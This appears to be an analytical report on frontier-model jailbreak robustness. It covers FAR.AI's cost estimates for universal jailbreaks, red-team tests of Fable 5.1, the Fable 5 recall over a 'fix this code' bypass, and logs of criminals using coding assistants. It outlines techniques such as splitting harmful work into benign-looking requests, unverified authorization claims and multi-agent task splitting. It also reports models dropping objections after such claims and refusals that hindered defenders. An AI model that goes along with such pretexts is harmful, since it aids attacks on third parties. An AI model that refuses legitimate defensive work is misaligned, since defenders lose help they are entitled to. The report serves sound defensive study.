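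Timm and colleagues started with 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Few work alone, so the researchers wrote software to combine them. The software drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

Each combination went through up to three stages of testing. The first stage used eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a combination worked on at least half of a domain's requests, it was tested on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, it was tested on the full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed that it complied, addressed the attacker's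 goal and contained enough harmful detail.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations the expert red-teamer chose were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The red-teamer hadn't tailored these choices to any particular model, so someone with that much experience would hardly have to search for a way into Grok.

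A newer model wasn't necessarily safer. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

The two strongest models held against all 1,500 combinations, but they seem to rely on different layers of defense. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's safeguards blocked all of them before the model could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked most of the biology and cyber requests but almost none of the chemical ones, which the model itself refused.

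### Two ways to calculate the cost

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 as averages, dividing its spending on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure it is reliable, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming the first one.

In this calculation, the attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining combinations on about 100. The estimate also discounts near-duplicates, because ten variations on one trick exploit the same weakness.

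| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The choice of method makes a large difference. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a simple average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, compared with $206 here.

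FAR.AI's claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold also mixes the two methods, since the $58 is a simple average and the $14,000 comes from the stricter calculation. By the stricter method, the median domain costs $164 to break for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the strongest models cost at least 87 times as much to break as Grok and at least 36 times as much as Gemini. The gap is still very large, and the order of the models stays the same.

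### How finding nothing gives a lower bound

FAR.AI never broke Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could still estimate a minimum cost of breaking them. If a share p of all the combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 0.3%, so the researchers can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n failures and no successes, the true success rate is probably below 3 ÷ n.

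If at most 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker drawing them at random must test at least 333 on average to find one. Testing that many costs at least $14,200, or about $43 per combination.

This is a bound on the average cost, so some attackers would spend less. If p were exactly 0.3%, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 combinations, for a little over $4,000. The result is also consistent with a large number of jailbreaks, since 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

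The red-teamer's failures suggest that the true cost of random search could be much higher. Against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the red-teamer's choices were 12 and 26 times as likely to work as random ones. If they were at least 12 times as likely to work against Fable 5, finding no working combination among 500 would put the share of combinations that work below about 0.05% and the average cost of random search above $80,000. But the red-teamer's intuition may help less against a model they can't break.

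The bound is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, regardless of which company's model was attacked, so it is better treated as a rough threshold than as an estimate for a particular model. It also depends on what companies charge, because a price cut makes the same search cheaper even if the safeguards are just as good. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, less than for its predecessor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

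However, the figure excludes the cost of being caught. An attacker testing hundreds of combinations would send thousands of plainly harmful requests, and replacing banned accounts could cost more than the queries, as the earlier calculation about bans suggests.

### What the search could have missed

FAR.AI's automated judges may have made the 75% bar stricter than it sounds. People who checked a sample of 600 answers found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the judges missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would score about 61% and fall below the bar.

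The problem was worse in biology, where the judges missed a third of the successes in a small sample. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score 67%. The judges recognized the ten biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, so their miss rate can't have been that high for every attack. They probably missed mainly partial or vague answers. Still, missed successes may partly explain why all four models appeared strong in biology.

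A more important omission is adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out because of their cost. The leaderboard's prices therefore apply to an attacker who keeps trying but learns nothing from failed attempts.

The results for GPT-5.5 clearly show that an expert who adapts can break safeguards for less than the minimum price of random search. FAR.AI also tested that model and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, but the Institute's experts broke its cyber safeguards in about six hours. If an expert costs $200 an hour, that is $1,200 of labor, less than a tenth of the $14,200 minimum for random search. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, and few people are as skilled as the Institute's testers.

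### The Fable 5 bounty and the Fable 5.1 tests

Anthropic has let outsiders use adaptive attacks on its models. A public bounty before the launch of Fable 5 reportedly drew about 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but found two that each worked on a single task. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic judged that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

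The thousand hours spent on the Fable 5 bounty were not a severe test by the standard of the 2025 public challenge. If participants in that challenge spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they took about 2,600 hours to break its classifiers. A safeguard no stronger than those classifiers could easily have survived the bounty, although the two contests covered different subjects.

Soon after the bounty, a jailbreak led to Fable 5's recall, and the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

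Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes testing by Trajectory Labs, a contractor. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

If a team has a constant chance of success per hour, the rule of three suggests that 74 hours without a universal jailbreak puts the average time needed above roughly 25 hours. The Institute needed six or seven hours against earlier models. But the chance probably isn't constant, because testers learn as they go. Trajectory's staff may also be less skilled than the Institute's.

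The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's policy allowed one, since the model had only found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers divided the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten produced a working attack, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without help from Fable 5.1. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would test this.

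Two other firms had even less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that can make 400 calls to the model, detect which attempts the safeguards block, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. In a test that covered only cyberattacks, Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

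Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. However, a jailbreak normally has to be easy to find and use, as well as broad, to be graded critical. One that took a specialist months to find could work on every harmful request and still not qualify.

### Adam Gleave's change of mind

Adam Gleave, chief executive and co-founder of FAR.AI, has worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade, and for much of that time he argued that attackers had the advantage. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about the leaderboard, he said the problem now looks "defense dominant with the right technologies". He limited this claim to stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns.

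Gleave's main reason is that a jailbreak has to achieve much more than the attacks he used to study. To fool an image classifier, an attacker only has to change a single label. A jailbreak has to get the model to understand a harmful request and keep helping for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor. Gleave's team can usually get the model itself to comply, but has trouble stopping it from writing about the harmful plan in its chain of thought. If he could keep only one safeguard, he would choose a monitor that reads both the chain of thought and the answer.

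Defenders also have an advantage in repairing safeguards, because they can cheaply retrain a separate classifier instead of the large model, which is slow and expensive to retrain. Gleave compares a new jailbreak to a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. A jailbreak may keep working for a long time if the attacker uses it sparingly, but large-scale use will probably alert the developer and lead to a fix.

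Developers can also block a wide area around a dangerous subject if few customers need it, though this can affect harmless questions. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the safeguards classified the question as biology and passed it to a weaker model.

Gleave makes two large exceptions. One is dual-use work, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, investigators had to analyze the attack with an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help. Gleave thinks developers should answer many dual-use requests and accept that some people will abuse the answers. The other is open-weight models. FAR.AI tests every leading one and has never needed more than a few hours to break it.

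### How well the numbers support him

Gleave estimates that his team needs on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best models. The Institute recorded times from ten minutes to about seven hours for earlier models. Trajectory spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without success, which is consistent with Gleave's estimate. These figures come from different teams and subjects, but they all suggest that the best safeguards have become much harder to break.

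A serious attacker can still afford weeks of work. Three weeks at 40 hours a week and $200 an hour would cost $24,000, which would deter most individuals but not a government or a rich criminal gang. Gleave concedes as much in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, so by "defense dominant" he can't mean that the best attackers fail.

Defending a model also still takes more work than attacking it. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. If 50 people worked full time for a year, the developer spent about 100,000 hours on safeguards that one expert can break in 120 hours. This comparison understates the value of the defense, because the safeguards also stop many other attackers and an attacker has to start again after each repair.

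The share of time an attacker has a working jailbreak may be a more useful measure. Suppose an expert takes three weeks to find a jailbreak, uses it for a week until the developer blocks it, and then starts looking for another. The expert has a working jailbreak a quarter of the time. If each search takes six hours instead, the expert has one almost all the time. But if the expert is discreet and the developer takes 12 weeks to notice, the expert has one 80% of the time even with three-week searches. Gleave's case therefore depends on how quickly developers detect jailbreaks as well as how long attackers take to find them.

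Detection may get harder. Gleave relies heavily on the chain of thought, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its own chain of thought. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Resellers also make bans less effective. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has one through a reseller. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 before a customer can use the latest model. An attacker who lost 100 accounts before succeeding would then forfeit up to $50,000, more than the labor cost in the three-week example.

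The Fable 5.1 tests support his exception for dual-use work. The testers made progress only by asking for things that Anthropic permits, and a better classifier can't stop that without also blocking legitimate requests. Biology was supposed to be easier to defend because developers could accept blocking so much. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI ran its tests in July, so its clean result in biology applies to the stricter version.

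An attacker also doesn't need to break Fable 5's safeguards if they can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58, so the best safeguards protect only the abilities that weaker or less protected models lack. Gleave thinks the easiest gains now would come from improving the worst-defended models. FAR.AI points out that every weakness it found is of a known type that other companies already defend against.

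Open-weight models limit how long this protection can last. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put them four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that developers guard well in a hosted model will be available within months in an open-weight model that an expert can break in an afternoon. Gleave prefers to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbreak can unlock less harmful knowledge. The Institute has seen early evidence that this can work, but doesn't yet know how well developers can remove harmful knowledge without also losing useful knowledge.

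## What has happened to models in public use

Red-teamers attack a model with permission and usually report what they find. Once a model is on sale, criminals and hobbyists attack it too, and many of them report nothing. A government may also intervene. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, withdrew on June 12 and brought back on July 1.

### The recall of Fable 5

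On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much heavier safeguards. When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the service passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify security flaws in software, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on Thursday, June 11, during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon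 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration considered the evidence sufficient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was limited and not a serious threat.

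According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. The government made its first concession on June 26, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

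The shutdown took less than five hours from the written order, and restoring access took 19 days. Anthropic's 2025 plan had allowed one to ten days for most repairs. The company's account doesn't include the date the new classifier was ready, so the 19 days may be due more to the negotiation than to the difficulty of the repair.

The recall also affected other models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on June 26 OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks in its models and to notify the government of malicious activity.

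### What the bypass unlocked

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She describes the experiment in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the patches.

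A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use a request for a fix to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris accepts that this ability helps both attackers and defenders, but thinks defenders need it too much to give it up. She thinks that the researchers made ordinary defensive requests and that the model answered them as it should have.

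The government worried about what else a bypass might allow. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so none posed the same threat. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further worry that China might copy the model by training another on its answers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Amodei had been told of the jailbreak and refused to fix it.

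Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could do this too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic had mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known flaws, not the exploit.

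These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing an attacker couldn't already get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have achieved on harder code. Because the flaws were known or planted, the tests can't show whether a request to fix a complicated program would have led Fable 5 to a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Testing the technique on code with difficult, undisclosed flaws would help check that claim.

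Outsiders had little information about the threat. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and Anthropic had chosen her. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls, but she acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their main argument, that other models already did the same work, didn't depend on the report. The order gave no specific details of the threat.

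### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, and the same task can move from one to another as other tools improve:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
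| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

As a safety margin, Anthropic blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and only requests above 50 are truly dangerous. An attacker finds a way to word requests so that each scores 20 points lower. If the developer blocks everything above 50, the attacker can get answers to requests with a true score of up to 70. If the developer blocks everything above 20, the attacker can get answers only up to a true score of 40, which is still harmless. However, honest users then lose answers to harmless requests that score between 20 and 50, and a stronger jailbreak that lowers scores by more than 30 points would still get dangerous requests through.

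Amazon's finding mostly fits this picture. The researchers got help with flaws that other models could find, which Anthropic classifies as low-risk work, and Anthropic lists fixing known flaws as benign. The exploit fits less well, because Anthropic classifies writing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks their automatic generation. In that one case the bypass seems to have gone beyond the margin, although a small model could produce the same result.

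Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. The new classifier nearly always blocks the particular technique, so she was wrong about that, but she was right that a fix would make the model somewhat less useful to defenders. Anthropic hasn't published how many more false positives the classifier produces, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was worth it.

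In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that defenders now get a weaker model for daily work while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models. According to the open letter, the launch safeguards were already so strict that they had become a joke among security professionals.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm to honest users, since they still get an answer. But an attacker whose request triggers the new classifier may also get much the same help from Opus 4.8 as from Fable 5. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, and in Moussouris's account Fable 5 was the only model that refused the original request. The repair therefore protects the public only where Fable 5 would have done noticeably better than Opus 4.8.

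### Rating the finding from CJS-0 to CJS-4

When the government acted, the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic then drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The level depends on the sum of scores for four criteria. Here is how Amazon's finding does on each, going by the published descriptions:

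| Criterion | Question | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No gain shown |
| Breadth | On how many tasks or kinds of flaw does it work? | Several flaws, one main task |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work turns it into an attack? | Simple request, several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain it? | Very easily |

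A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however high its other three scores are.

The rating therefore depends on the judgment that there was no capability gain. If the technique could have led Fable 5 to find even a few flaws that other models could not, capability gain would score above zero. The scores for the other criteria would then count, and discoverability would be close to its maximum, because asking a model to fix code takes no special skill. The government and Anthropic could both use this scale and still disagree, for the same reason they disagreed in June.

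Assessors may raise a rating above the calculated level but may not lower it. One permitted reason for raising it is that the developer has no fix available soon. If Moussouris had been right that the behavior couldn't be fixed, that might have justified a higher rating. Anthropic has a commercial interest in low ratings, so it is sensible to allow assessors discretion only to raise them. But this discretion doesn't help much if the developer also decides whether there was any capability gain.

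### Pliny and other public claims

A hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch. He said on X that he had used several AI agents to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

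Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. The company said the post showed that users could bypass the model's own refusals, but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed those classifiers to produce dangerous material.

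Screenshots can't settle this. The fallback to Opus 4.8 is one innocent explanation for outputs from another model, since a user could easily mistake its answer for Fable 5's. Anthropic also didn't publish the evidence from its usage review. The public record shows at most that Pliny got the model to say things it would normally decline to say. That is a failure of refusal training, but it is a jailbreak of the whole system only if the answers gave help that the safeguards were meant to block.

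A more systematic claim came from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner based on them. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalog worked on three successive Anthropic models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. All 11 were known before Fable 5 existed. 0DIN lost access before it finished testing, so the shorter test may explain part of the drop from 91 to 11. Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks the catalog holds or how harmful the answers were. The numbers suggest that Anthropic had blocked many old techniques, but not that Fable 5 was eight times as hard to break as Opus 4.8.

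Hall also blames Pliny's post for the recall. Fortune and Axios trace it mainly to Amazon, although CyberScoop mentions another researcher's claim.

Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relays a thread by Vitto Rivabella, a security researcher, who said in early July that he had partly bypassed the repaired model, with its new classifier, after rewording his requests many times. He said that the safeguards were hard to bypass consistently and that the material he obtained included disinformation, which the cybersecurity classifiers are not meant to block. Red Hot Cyber presents the story as a rumor. If the story is accurate, the attack was laborious and unreliable, and the system still mostly worked.

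On December 5, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a complaint that is more troubling if true. In July, a researcher and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute's CERT group described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots. The researcher says that one still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about it. Anthropic fixed the problem Amazon found within weeks, but it was under pressure from a government that had taken its best model off the market. A jailbreak that only a few researchers complain about may go unfixed for much longer, and if a company can repair a safeguard but doesn't, that safeguard is in practice a static defense.

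### An old jailbreak on a new DeepSeek model

The closest thing to a purely static defense in public use is the refusal training of an open-weight model. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). They asked it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request, so it would have received a perfect score on a test without jailbreaks.

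They then tried three attacks, none of which took much skill:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Public jailbreak for an earlier model | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| New jailbreak | User's message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New jailbreak | Both of these and the start of the reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The fastest attack was also the most successful. Someone had posted it on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, the previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. Jain and colleagues had found that attacks seldom carry over to a different model, but DeepSeek's two models presumably share much of their training, and the company's changes between them did not remove this weakness. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so there was almost no jailbreak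 tax.

A fixed attack was enough to break DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the model's developer could have found it by searching social media. The attack didn't need an expert, but even at the $200 an hour used earlier for an expert's time, 15 minutes would cost $50.

Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added classifiers or blocked the old jailbreak, so the weakness there was partly its choice. But DeepSeek also released the model for download, and it can't recall those copies. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because every user's request went through servers that it or its partners controlled. A business that runs DeepSeek's model can add its own filters, but they don't stop an attacker who runs a private copy.

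The same is true of fixes in a later version. They help people who switch to it, but an attacker can keep using the old version while it is still capable enough to be useful.

### What criminals typed

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers looking for jailbreaks rather than from people who want to commit crimes. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

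Talos found that users usually claimed to own the target or to have permission to test it, and the model accepted this without checking. Calling the work a security competition or a bug bounty also helped. Other users split a project across several sessions, or saved a general claim of authorization that the model would read at the start of each new session. Talos found no elaborate codes or other sophisticated tricks.

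One user worked with a model to develop tools for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model had already built the basic system when it emerged that almost 2,000 Android televisions were connecting. It then expressed suspicion and objected repeatedly. In another case, a model warned that a mass mailing to tens of millions of addresses was close to phishing, but dropped the objection after the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients had once been members of his site.

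Refusals sometimes held. One model declined to run an exploit against a live website for a user without written authorization, and refused to build a form for stealing login details. The same user got help with password attacks elsewhere after briefly claiming to own the site. A Spanish-speaking user argued at length with a model that wouldn't attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to a model without safeguards. That model quickly found weaknesses, and the operation later copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

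Hephaestus, a toolkit that Talos linked to several break-ins in Southeast Asia, was more carefully designed. It split each intrusion among more than a dozen specialized agents, so that no agent had the whole plan, and it described the tasks in neutral terms. Talos found little or no sign of refusals. Glukhov and colleagues described this strategy in theory, and it worked here for operators who already knew how to combine the tasks.

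Skill mattered at least as much as access. Getting past the safeguard was often easier than the rest of the attack, which could still fail. The person who got help with password attacks had a model try about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. A Chinese-speaking user obtained recordings from live camera services but failed to take over the server behind one of them, even though a coding assistant ran more than 4,200 actions.

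We can't tell from the logs how the best-defended models perform. Talos describes its findings as applying across platforms and doesn't break down success rates by model version. Some of the activity, such as mass mailing, is outside the scope of the strictest cybersecurity classifiers, and much of the rest could have been legitimate. One set of files, with more than 40 findings, seems to come from an honest researcher working within the rules of a bug bounty, and a safeguard that refused everyone in the logs would have stopped that work as well.

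The sample overrepresents careless hackers, since careful ones don't leave their files exposed. The hackers in it may have had less need to hide their purpose from the model than someone asking about weapons. Anyone who gave up after two refusals would have left little for Talos to find, so the sample makes the safeguards look worse than they were.

Reports of individual intrusions support the same conclusion but include more persistent attackers. Google Cloud describes a group it tracks as UNC2814, which had Gemini act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in network devices. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* describes logs from the attackers' own servers that contain repeated jailbreak attempts and revised prompts, so the attackers evidently met some resistance and adapted to it. They collected about 150 gigabytes of data from organizations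 linked to the Mexican government.

Wrongly refusing a defender can be as serious as wrongly helping an attacker. Cisco Talos calls this problem a "safety penalty" and reports that a refusal by Hugging Face's usual cloud model during the July break-in delayed the company's response. Some criminals have got past the same kinds of safeguard with weak excuses. Better classification of the text alone can't fully solve this, because attackers and defenders may need to ask for the same thing, so the developer also has to know something about who is asking.

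### Bans, barred customers and resellers

Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and stop the people using them. If misuse goes unnoticed for longer than that, a later search of the records may not find it.

The Talos logs suggest that some users faced little risk of being banned. The coding assistant in the camera case ran its 4,200 actions over two sessions. If each action had carried an independent 0.1% risk of a ban, the account would have had a 1.5% chance of lasting that long. The real risk per action was probably lower, at least for work of this kind, though long logs necessarily come from accounts that survived. The logs also don't show whether the company closed the account later. Hephaestus ran campaigns for several months, but its operators could also use local models, which nobody can ban them from using.

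The recall showed that Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, even when a government order depended on it. A company that knows so little about its customers can close an account but will often struggle to keep out the person behind it.

Its rules on China offer a partial test. Axios reported in June that the company was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, but the resellers Gleave described suggest many people get around the rules. The Center for AI Safety also reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. At 1,000 exchanges a day, a single account would need nearly 80 years to send that many. If the accusation is right, Alibaba must have had many accounts, or a few with very high limits, before Anthropic stopped it or spoke up.

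The case is relevant to bans because it concerns a customer that Anthropic meant to exclude altogether, although copying a model's abilities is different from jailbreaking it and may take only ordinary-looking questions. Resellers complicate bans by mixing many people's requests in one account. The developer may then ban hundreds of honest users along with one attacker, while the attacker moves to another reseller.

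None of these cases shows how many attempts a determined jailbreaker gets before a ban, or how much a replacement account costs. The earlier calculation requires both numbers, and developers could publish them without revealing how their monitoring works.

### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

The public learned of Amazon's bypass because Amazon reported it and a government reacted. Someone who wanted to use the bypass for crime would have kept quiet, and their request to fix code would have looked like millions of others. Anthropic's statement that it found no dangerous misuse in its records covers only what its reviewers could recognize.

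The method biologists use to count fish in a lake might help estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams search the same model independently. One finds 10 jailbreaks, the other finds 12, and 3 are on both lists. The second team found 3 of the first team's 10, so its 12 are probably about 30% of the total, which puts the total near 40. The teams know of 19 between them, leaving about 21 undiscovered. Some jailbreaks are surely easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the estimate is too low. Anthropic now accepts reports on Fable 5 through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, so it could compare them with catalogs like 0DIN's.

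For now, most of what outsiders know about Fable 5's safeguards comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when the recall happened. Anthropic is the source for the 99% figure, the comparison with weaker models and the opinion of government testers, whom it quotes as calling both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published the National Security Agency's review, which might support a different view. Fable 5 is also a single case, in which a friendly company found the flaw and the developer had strong reasons to fix it quickly.
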